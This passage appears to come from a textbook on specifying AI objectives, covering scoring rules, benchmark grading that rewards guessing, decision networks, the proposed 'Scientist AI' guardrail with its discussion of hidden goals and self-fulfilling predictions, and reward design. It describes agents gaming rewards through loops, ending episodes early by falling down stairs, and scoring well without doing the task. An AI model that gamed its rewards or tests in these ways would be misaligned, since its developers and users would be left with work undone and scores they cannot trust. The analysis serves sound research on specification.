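A scoring rule is *proper* if a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns. To see that the Brier score is proper, let b be the probability the system assigns and p the one it states. Its expected score is

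b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term is the same whatever the system states, and the squared term is smallest when p = b. With b = 0.7, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30.

Without the squaring, the rule is improper. If the score is the plain distance between answer and outcome, an honest answer of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, and claiming certainty improves it to 0.30. A system trained on this score would therefore learn to exaggerate.

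The *logarithmic score*, −ln of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a system gives a false statement a probability of 0.99, its Brier score is 0.98, just under the maximum of 1. Its logarithmic score is 4.6 and grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 1.

Proper scores favour systems that use their evidence. A system that ignores the camera and always answers 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Using the camera improves the expected score to 0.048.

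### Why right-or-wrong tests encourage guessing

Most tests of language models don't require answers as probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading, with no credit for "I don't know". One is SWE-bench, the set of software repair tasks described earlier, where an admission of failure and a broken patch both score zero.

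When a test gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, the expected score of an answer is the probability that it is right. Some answer always has a probability above zero, so declining to answer is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. On a right-or-wrong test, these answers score the same as "I don't know", and a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

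Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability c has an expected score of

c − (1 − c)k

The designer chooses a threshold t and wants answering to be worthwhile only above it. At c = t, the expected score should therefore be exactly 0. Solving t − (1 − t)k = 0 gives

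k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3, and 0.9 requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but by their own formula that belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

In the parcel example, a system whose confidence in "yes" is 0.977 should answer "yes" at a threshold of 0.9, where its expected score is 0.77. At a threshold of 0.99, the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 points and the expected score is −1.29, so the system should say "I don't know". If the camera reports an empty desk, the system's confidence in "no" is 0.64, so it should answer "no" at a threshold of 0.5 but say "I don't know" at 0.75.

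Earlier researchers penalized wrong answers too, but mostly in special tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, with the threshold stated in each question's instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a model that guesses often ranks higher when the penalty is small, and one that often declines to answer ranks higher when it is large, so the ranking depends on a number the models were not given. If the threshold is stated, the same model can be best at every setting. Evaluators can also raise the threshold and check whether the model declines to answer more often.

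A wrong birthday still carries the same penalty as a wrong dose of medicine. Better grading would also not remove every error. Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that it could use to work them out.

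### From an answer to a decision

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do. Suppose the front desk can notify the recipient at once or send someone to check first. Checking costs 2 points. Notifying costs nothing if A is there, but a wasted trip by the recipient costs 50. The expected scores are:

| Camera | Probability that A arrived | Notify at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a parcel | 0.977 | −1.14 | −2 |
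| Reports an empty desk | 0.36 | −32 | −2 |
| Switched off | 0.9 | −5 | −2 |

The desk should notify the recipient only if the camera reports a parcel. If the penalty for a wasted trip were more than 87.5 points, the desk should check even when the camera reports one. A better inference engine could not determine that penalty, because it depends on how much the recipient minds a wasted trip.

A *decision network* is a diagram that combines probabilities and utilities in one specification. It has chance nodes for uncertain facts, decision nodes for choices, and utility nodes for values. For each piece of evidence, the solver returns the choice with the highest expected utility. An arrow from "camera report" to "notify" means that the desk sees the report before deciding. If the designer forgets this arrow, the solver picks the single choice that is best on average, so the desk checks every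 time.

We can use the same network to calculate what a question is worth. Without the camera, the best choice scores −2. With it, the desk notifies with probability 0.875 and checks otherwise, for an expected score of 0.875 × (−1.14) + 0.125 × (−2) = −1.25. The camera is therefore worth 0.75 points per parcel, and the office shouldn't pay more than that for it.

DTProbLog, a language based on the logic programming language Prolog, does the same job with facts and rules. A number before a fact is its probability, a question mark makes it a decision, and `\+` means "not":

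```
0.977::arrived.
?::notify.
wasted_trip :- notify, \+ arrived.
check :- \+ notify.
utility(wasted_trip, -50).
utility(check, -2).
```

The solver decides whether `notify` should be true. The logical rules are separate from the utilities, so a designer can change the utility of a wasted trip by editing only one line.

This is enough for a single decision. For a long series of decisions, designers usually add up a value for each step and maximise the expected return. Some researchers turn the problem back into a query by asking which actions are probable given that the plan succeeded.

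### Finding out as a goal

Another way to connect questions with actions is to make knowledge itself a goal, so that the agent acts until it has the answer. Such goals are harder to specify than they look. Suppose an agent has to find out the colour of a door, and its goal is written as "the agent knows what colour the door is". The agent can satisfy this goal by painting the door blue, because it then knows the colour.

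The designer meant the colour that the door had when they asked. Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, introduced a notation for this, which Golden explains along with two related ones. In their language SADL, the designer labels each goal:

| Label | Requirement | What the agent may do to the door |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfy` | The agent knows the fact's value at the end | Paint it, with or without looking first |
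| `initially` | By the end, the agent knows the value the fact had at the start | Look first, then paint it |
| `hands-off` | The agent doesn't change the fact | Look at it, but never paint it |

An action that changes a fact can't achieve an `initially` goal about it, because the change only hides the original value. The agent can still look at the colour and then paint over it, so a designer who wants to know the colour and keep it needs both `initially` and `hands-off`.

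Combining labels also allows goals that most planners of the time could not express. One is to find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it kr.tex. This goal identifies the file by a name it will no longer have when the plan ends. Another is tidiness, which lets the agent change something as long as it restores the original value. For example, a robot could open a cupboard to look inside if it closes the door again.

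SADL similarly distinguishes actions' effects that *cause* a fact to become true from those that *observe* whether it is true. Each fact can be true, false or unknown. Petrick and Bacchus go further in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*. Their planner works directly on a description of what the agent knows, and each action updates that knowledge.

Many earlier planners required an agent to know in advance that an action would have the desired effect. To show why this is too strict, Golden uses the example of finding out whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15. The obvious method is to dial that number, but an agent that must know the combination before it dials can't use the action that would reveal the answer.

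Golden's planner, PUCCINI, can act first and verify afterwards. Suppose its goal is to compress a file, and it runs a command that compresses everything in a folder. This works only if the file was in the folder when the command ran, so PUCCINI has to confirm that by observation. Moving the file into the folder afterwards would not help, because the command would already have run without it.

This freedom makes planners more useful, but it also gives the designer more to rule out. An agent that may learn by trying could open a safe by dialling every combination, which Golden notes would be a bad idea if the safe had an alarm. The specification must then include the alarm, either as a penalty for setting it off or as a condition that the agent may not change.

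### An AI that only answers

Some researchers would prefer a powerful AI that takes no actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*. It takes a question X, with some context, and a possible answer Y, and outputs the probability of Y given X.

The system has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An *inference machine* averages their predictions. If two equally plausible theories put the chance that a new drug causes harm at 40% and 0%, the answer is 20%. A system that picked one theory could confidently report 0%.

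Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system would have knowledge without goals. They compare it with a classifier trained on the logarithmic score, which gives the classifier no preference between outcomes. If the designer gave "harmful" cases twice the weight of "harmless" ones, the classifier would have a preference, and its best answer would be 0.67 when the true probability of harm was 0.5.

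The training data must also distinguish facts from claims. Language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and people lie, make mistakes and pursue goals. Scientist AI would instead store most text as "this author wrote X" and treat the truth of X as a separate, unobserved fact. A user could then ask whether X is true rather than whether somebody would say it.

One main use of Scientist AI would be as a *guardrail*, a check on what other AI systems do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would predict the consequences, and ordinary code would compare these predictions with fixed safety thresholds. Depending on the result, the patch could go ahead, wait for more checks or a person's approval, or be replaced by a safer fallback.

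Someone still has to choose those thresholds. In a follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure how much an answer or action raises the log-odds of harm, compared with withholding it. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They increase by about 0.70 if the risk rises from 1% to 2%, and by about 0.69 if it rises from one in a million to two in a million. Because the measure responds to the ratio between the risks, a designer who cares about the absolute number of accidents would need a further rule.

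One objection to this plan is that answers change the world too. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. If the system had instead predicted that the bank would survive, that might also have proved correct. A system that could choose between two such answers would have some power over events, and one trained for long-run accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable.

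Bengio and colleagues reply that training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after it answers, and that users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Asking this avoids the problem, but it doesn't always tell users what they need to know. A regulator who intends to publish the forecast, for example, needs to know what will happen once people read it. For such cases, the 2026 version leaves the choice among self-fulfilling answers to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit.

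Users could also turn the system into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and includes the result in the next query. Bengio and colleagues accept this and suggest that a second copy of the system could block dangerous questions and answers, but they also say that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. The 2026 safety argument explicitly excludes deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor.

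Contradictory questions are another weak point. If the premise of a question has probability zero, the formula for conditional probability divides by zero, and no answer is more accurate than any other. This is the probabilistic version of an inconsistent knowledge base, which entails every statement. A hidden goal could then influence the answer without making it less accurate, so Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely. That would also exclude some legitimate questions about rare disasters, unless the designer sets the limit carefully.

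The hardest objection is that training might produce a system with goals of its own by accident. The 2026 paper answers with a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

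The paper proves the inequality but argues less formally that both numbers are small. R should be small because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. The first argument is persuasive for elaborate schemes, but it doesn't apply to disasters that a single wrong answer could cause, which the paper leaves out. The second depends on how real training behaves, and it would fail if training favoured some harmless-looking feature that happened to accompany dangerous behaviour.

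The design is also incomplete. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. It assumes that a system trained mostly on records of what people said will learn to judge what is true, even in fields with few direct measurements. The paper says that experiments must confirm this assumption.

Even a guardrail that estimated the probability of harm perfectly would be limited by its data. If nothing in the data suggests that a software patch could disable a hospital's alarms, the correct probability of harm given that data is low, and the guardrail will let the patch through.

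## Writing a reward function

An agent that makes a long series of decisions needs an objective that covers all of them. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns a policy that maximizes the expected total. The designer has to choose what earns reward, how large each number is, when the task ends and how much weight to give later rewards.

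### The Markov decision process

Most reinforcement learning problems take the form of a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) lists its six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the probability of starting in each state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what happens next. The reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

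The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. It equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so we can calculate values backwards from the end of a task.

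Suppose delivering A is again worth 20 points and each move subtracts 1, but a fall now also subtracts F points, and γ is 1. In the last cell before the wet patch, the value is −1 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1F = 17 − 0.1F. Each cell further back is worth one point less, so from the hall the short route is worth 12 − 0.1F, while the dry route is still worth 10.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that this format is general enough for any objective. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines a version in which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), where they argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skills.

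Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent should receive a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had suggested combining several objectives in a weighted sum, but this rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets 4 and one of the other two always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the third policy best. A designer who wants neither score to be terrible would still choose the third policy.

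This example counts against weighted sums more than against single numbers, since the designer could reward the agent with the smaller of the two scores at the end of the errand. Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument, which seems stronger. An agent that learns about deliveries, delays and falls separately can adapt quickly when the designer changes their relative importance, while one that has only received the total may have to learn again. They also argue that maximising a single number makes harmful outcomes more likely, even if it is enough to produce intelligence.

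Bowling and colleagues then proved that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Since then, researchers have mostly debated whether goals have to satisfy those axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask researchers to stay open to other ways of describing goals, partly because people may be unable to compare experiences such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from what the hypothesis was meant to capture. Abel and Ho point out that much of the appeal of Markov rewards comes from how well they suit existing algorithms rather than from what they can express.

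### Choosing what earns reward

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use rewards to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Designers often don't follow this advice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that at least 13 used reward functions that encouraged particular ways of driving. For example, these functions added points for staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking, or subtracted points for changing lanes.

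A penalty for changing lanes is usually sensible, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In one racing task, the researchers reported that their cars drove worse lines than they could have, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

A designer who rewards outcomes needs a complete list of the ones that matter. For a car, Knox and colleagues include progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Any outcome the designer omits has no effect on the reward. Designers can also count an outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so together they may penalize that damage more than the designer intended.

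### Pricing risk and delay

In the parcel example, the short route is worth 12 − 0.1F points and the dry route 10, where F is the penalty for a fall. The robot should cross the wet patch if F is less than 20 and take the dry route if F is more than 20.

With the goal test "A is at the desk", the designer doesn't have to decide how bad a fall is, because both routes pass the test. A reward function always sets a penalty F for a fall, and F is 0 if the designer doesn't mention falls.

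To find out how much risk a given F accepts, let q be the probability of a fall on the short route. A successful trip is worth 20 − 6 = 14 points. A fall costs F and also forfeits the 20 points for delivery, so the two routes tie when 14 − q(20 + F) = 10, which gives

q = 4 / (20 + F)

| Cost of a fall, F | Highest risk worth taking to save 4 moves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
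| 380 | 1% |
| 3,980 | 0.1% |

A designer who leaves falls out of the reward accepts a one-in-five chance of losing a parcel to save four moves, which few people would knowingly do. It is easier to choose an acceptable risk from the right-hand column first and then solve for F.

The penalty for delay matters just as much. The 4 in the formula is the total penalty for the four extra moves on the dry route. If the penalty were half a point per move instead of one, the 4 would become 2, and every risk in the table would be half as large.

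Knox and colleagues used the same method on nine published driving rewards. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashes the higher score.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway loses 90. The car breaks even with nine successful trips per crash, or one crash every 95 km. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would score better by driving than by staying parked. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but neither explains so large a gap.

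Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. If they wanted no more than one crash per million kilometres in this example, they would have to set the penalty at about a million points. An agent that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, so with that penalty it would correctly learn not to drive at all, and might never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves.

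### Deciding when the episode ends

An *episode* is one run of the task. Rewards and penalties after it ends don't count, which Bowling and colleagues represent by treating the ending as a step with a discount factor of 0. If the remaining penalties would outweigh the remaining rewards, the agent therefore does better by ending the episode as soon as possible.

Suppose the desk is 40 moves away and the robot loses 1 point at every step, even if it waits. A staircase is three moves away, and the robot is sure to fall if it drives onto it. The penalty for falling is 10 points, and a fall ends the episode. Delivering the parcel earns 20 points, for a return of 20 − 40 = −20, while driving down the stairs has a return of −3 − 10 = −13. The best policy is therefore to take the stairs. The designer can prevent this by making the penalty for a fall larger than 17 points, or by continuing to subtract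 a point for each step after a fall until a fixed time limit.

The opposite mistake is to let the episode continue after the robot has earned its reward. If the robot receives 20 points every time it puts parcel A on the desk, it can collect points indefinitely by picking the parcel up and putting it down again. The designer can prevent this by ending the episode at the first delivery or by giving the reward only once, which requires the state to record whether the robot has already received it.

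Published work often omits these details. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and the length of a time step.

### Choosing how far ahead the agent looks

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60% of its full value, compared with about 0.5% with a factor of 0.9. You can also think of a discount factor of 0.99 as a 1% chance, after every step, that the task stops and nothing more counts.

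Discounting also changes how large the penalty for a fall must be before the parcel robot should take the dry route. The table shows the minimum penalty, with delivery still worth 20 points and each move deducting 1.

| Discount factor | Short route | Dry route | Stay dry if F is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 − 0.1F | 10 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 11.27 − 0.095F | 8.71 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 5.94 − 0.059F | 1.24 | 80 |

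The main reason is that the dry route's reward arrives four moves later, so it is discounted more. A designer might set F to 50 and correctly expect the robot to stay dry. If a colleague then lowers the discount factor to 0.9 to speed up learning, the best policy crosses the wet patch, even though the reward function is unchanged.

This risk is realistic because people often treat the discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues note that researchers generally consider it correct not to discount rewards in tasks that end, but nearly all the driving papers discounted them anyway because it helps deep learning methods. It is safer to write down the discount factor the task calls for, and to train with a different one only after checking that it leads to the same behaviour.

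### Rewards that help the agent learn

A reward that only measures the outcome can be very hard to learn from. A robot that starts by moving at random may never reach the desk and so never receive the 20 points. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. The choice of reward can greatly affect learning. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. After the same amount of training with each one, the arm's success rate ranged from 0% to 89%.

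The obvious way to reward progress, adding points for each step towards the desk, can make stepping back and forth score higher than making the delivery. Suppose the hall is 6 grid steps from the desk, ignoring walls, and the designer adds 3 points for every move that reduces this distance. The dry route takes 10 moves, of which 8 lead closer and 2 lead away, so its return rises from 10 to 34. A robot that steps forward and back again gains 3 points and loses 2. If it repeats this until a time limit of 100 moves, it ends with 50 points and delivers nothing. Without a limit, its total grows forever.

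The loop is profitable because the robot doesn't pay anything back when it moves away. *Potential-based shaping* corrects this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over the first two steps of a trajectory, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

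The potential of the middle state cancels out. The same happens at every later step, so after T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the episode starts, so the agent can't affect it. Every policy gains or loses the same number of points, so the best policy is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999.

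Suppose the parcel robot's potential is −3 times its distance to the desk, with no discounting. A step closer now earns 3 points and a step away loses 3, so stepping forward and back earns no net bonus and loses 2 points for the moves. Both routes gain 18 points from the bonus, so they are worth 30 − 0.1F and 28. The choice between them still changes at F = 20.

The guarantee fails if the designer gets the details wrong. If a robot that has fallen keeps a potential of −3 instead of 0, each fall loses 3 extra points, and the choice changes at F = 17. If the agent discounts by 0.9 but the designer leaves γ out of the bonus, stepping forward and back earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 points in bonuses. In a task with no penalty for moving, that would make the loop attractive.

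The ideal potential of a state is its value under the best policy. With this potential, the agent only has to look one step ahead, because the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, but even a rough estimate, such as one based on distance, gives the agent some feedback before its first delivery.

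Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward as separate functions, and reporting the return from each. None of the eight papers with shaping that they examined in detail clearly separated the two. Without this separation, a designer can't tell whether a rising score means more deliveries or only more bonuses.

### How well people write rewards

Most designers choose a reward by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and train it again. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. Researchers also described to Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards for eight driving papers, and they had used trial and error for all eight.

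Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small task. An agent on a grid has to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After each step, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and had an hour in total.

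One simple, correct reward gave 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

The most common cause was misunderstanding how the agent uses the numbers. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Because the agent adds up these numbers, the best policy under this sensible-looking ranking is to drink forever and never eat. The agent can collect 0.3 points at every step by standing at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food risks several steps at −1. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters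 how often the agent visits a state.

Designing a reward by trial and error can also fit it to one learner. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for this task and found almost no correlation between their rankings at different discount factors. With one of these rewards, the learner spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger across 2,000 training episodes at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

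Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with a standard algorithm. The researchers call this overfitting, but their test was loose. It counted a participant if any discarded reward clearly beat the final one with any of three algorithms, regardless of which algorithm the participant had chosen. Most participants were students, and the study covered only one task. The finding that half of the participants wrote an incorrect reward is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm and the task had only four numbers to set.

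People without such training did surprisingly well in a 2025 study by Rani and colleagues. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car, then specified the behaviour as both a goal and a reward. They wrote correct rewards 47% of the time and correct goals only 18% of the time. Many listed conditions that were true partway through but not at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". Five other participants, who watched new videos showing which facts had stopped being true, got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right.

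In the main study, participants took an average of 149 seconds to write rewards and 82 seconds to write goals, and 87% found goals easier. These results don't contradict those of Booth and colleagues, because the tasks had no random events and no opportunities for an agent to get stuck in a loop. The size of each number matters most when those features are present, so the study provides little evidence of how well beginners would set the penalty for a fall or avoid rewarding a loop.

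### Signs of a bad reward

*Loops* are the easiest sign to notice. The robot keeps revisiting the same few cells, and its return is higher in longer episodes. The usual cause is a reward that the robot can earn repeatedly, such as a bonus for progress or for a delivery that it can undo.

*Stalling* has two common causes. The agent may have found a place where it can keep collecting reward, like the water in the hunger task. Or, if waiting carries no penalty, the penalties for doing the task may outweigh its rewards, as they did when the utilities of the soft goals were too low.

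*Early termination* appears in the training records as episodes that get shorter without an increase in successful deliveries. The designer should then check which event ends the episodes, and whether the agent avoids later penalties by causing that event.

Poor learning can produce the same symptoms, so the designer has to find out whether the reward is at fault. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the bad behaviour with that of a similar trajectory without the fault. In the shaping example, the loop earns 50 points and the direct delivery by the dry route earns 34, so a better learning algorithm would not help. If the delivery had the higher return, more training might help. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops this kind of comparison into a metric.

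A *high return with the task undone* is the hardest sign to spot, because the score looks good. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found examples in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned similar scores on the walking and crawling tasks, so the rewards were at fault, not only the training.

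The study had only two raters, both authors, but the failures were obvious. In another benchmark, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

Watching videos of the agent doesn't always expose such problems. The raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed the task correlated strongly with the benchmark score for tabletop robot arms (0.78), but weakly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). One likely reason is that a viewer can see whether an arm has pressed a button, but not how hard an assistive robot is pressing on a patient.

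## What a reward function cannot express

A designer can fix most bad rewards by changing the numbers, for instance by raising the penalty for a fall. But for some tasks no choice of numbers works, because a Markov reward depends only on the latest step and cannot express certain sets and rankings of behaviours.

Some of these limits disappear when the state includes more information. Others come from adding up rewards and averaging over outcomes, and extra information doesn't remove them.

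### What it means to express a task

Earlier, Alice could define a task for her learning agent Bob as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues specify what a reward has to do to express each one:

- For a *set of acceptable policies*, every acceptable policy must have the same expected return from the start state, and every other policy must have a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
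- For a *ranking of policies*, the expected returns must follow Alice's order. She may leave some pairs unranked.
- For a *ranking of trajectories* of a fixed length, the returns of the trajectories must follow her order. She could accept either a safe arrival at the goal within 30 steps or an arrival at a halfway point within 20.

They prove that for each definition there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho later restate the result for sets of policies as if it held in every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of policies.

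Some of the distinctions a reward function cannot express are trivial. For example, if two policies differ only in how they act in a state the agent never reaches, they always have the same return, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not.

### Vacuuming one room and mopping the other

A reward function can fail to express an objective even when there are only two states and two actions. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates forever between two rooms, and in each room it can vacuum or mop. The designer wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which. The state records only which room the robot is in.

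Let v₁ be the total discounted reward that the robot collects in room 1 if it always vacuums there, and m₁ the total if it always mops there. Define v₂ and m₂ in the same way for room 2. The robot visits the rooms on the same schedule whatever it does, so its return is the sum of one number for each room:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum room 1, mop room 2 | Yes | v₁ + m₂ |
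| Mop room 1, vacuum room 2 | Yes | m₁ + v₂ |
| Vacuum both | No | v₁ + v₂ |
| Mop both | No | m₁ + m₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to v₁ + m₁ + v₂ + m₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger. The sums are equal, so no reward function can express the task. For example, if both acceptable policies have a return of 10, the returns of the two unacceptable ones add up to 20, so at least one of those returns is 10 or more.

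The same argument applies to rankings of policies, since "acceptable above unacceptable" is one such ranking. It also applies to rankings of trajectories, if we count one visit to each room. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or how the robot moves between the rooms doesn't help.

For a similar reason, a reward function can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The state records only the robot's position, so the reward can't make moving left correct only when the robot's previous move was also left.

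Now suppose the designer only wants to rule out mopping both rooms. The three acceptable policies can't all have the same return, because mopping both rooms would then have that return too. A reward of 1 point for vacuuming a room and 0 for mopping it does rank all three above mopping both rooms. But a robot that maximises this reward will always vacuum both rooms, even though the other two policies are also acceptable.

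### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Designers don't have to discover such failures by trial and error. For any finite environment that they can describe fully, Abel and colleagues give a method that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. It uses a *linear program*, a standard type of problem in which a computer maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. For a set of acceptable policies, the method has four steps:

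1. For each relevant policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return.
3. Require each competing policy to have a return at least ε lower.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

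The rewards also need upper and lower limits, since otherwise doubling every reward would double ε.

The method compares the acceptable policies only with their *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Comparing every pair of policies would be infeasible, since an environment with just 20 states and 4 actions allows 1.1 trillion policies. If only one of them is acceptable, its fringe contains 20 × 3 = 60 policies.

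This is enough because an agent can turn any policy into a best one by a series of improvements, each of which changes the action in one state. If a best policy were unacceptable, a series starting from an acceptable policy would have to include a fringe policy, but every fringe policy is worse than the starting policy, so the best policies must be acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must then also include a fringe policy, so the starting policy is no better than that fringe policy and is worse than every acceptable one.

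For the cleaning robot, the fringe contains "vacuum both" and "mop both", and the largest possible ε is 0.

The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem when the rewards can take any value. If the designer allows only a few fixed values, finding a suitable reward can be NP-hard. The designer also has to know the environment, because a task may be expressible in each of two buildings even though no single reward expresses it in both.

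Abel and colleagues tried the method on the small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. With the designed reward, a standard learner quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. This is unsurprising, because the designed reward came from a complete description of the right behaviour.

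### How common inexpressible tasks are

Abel and colleagues estimated how often a reward exists by generating 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and running the linear program on each set. By default, the environment had 4 states and 3 actions, which allow 81 policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

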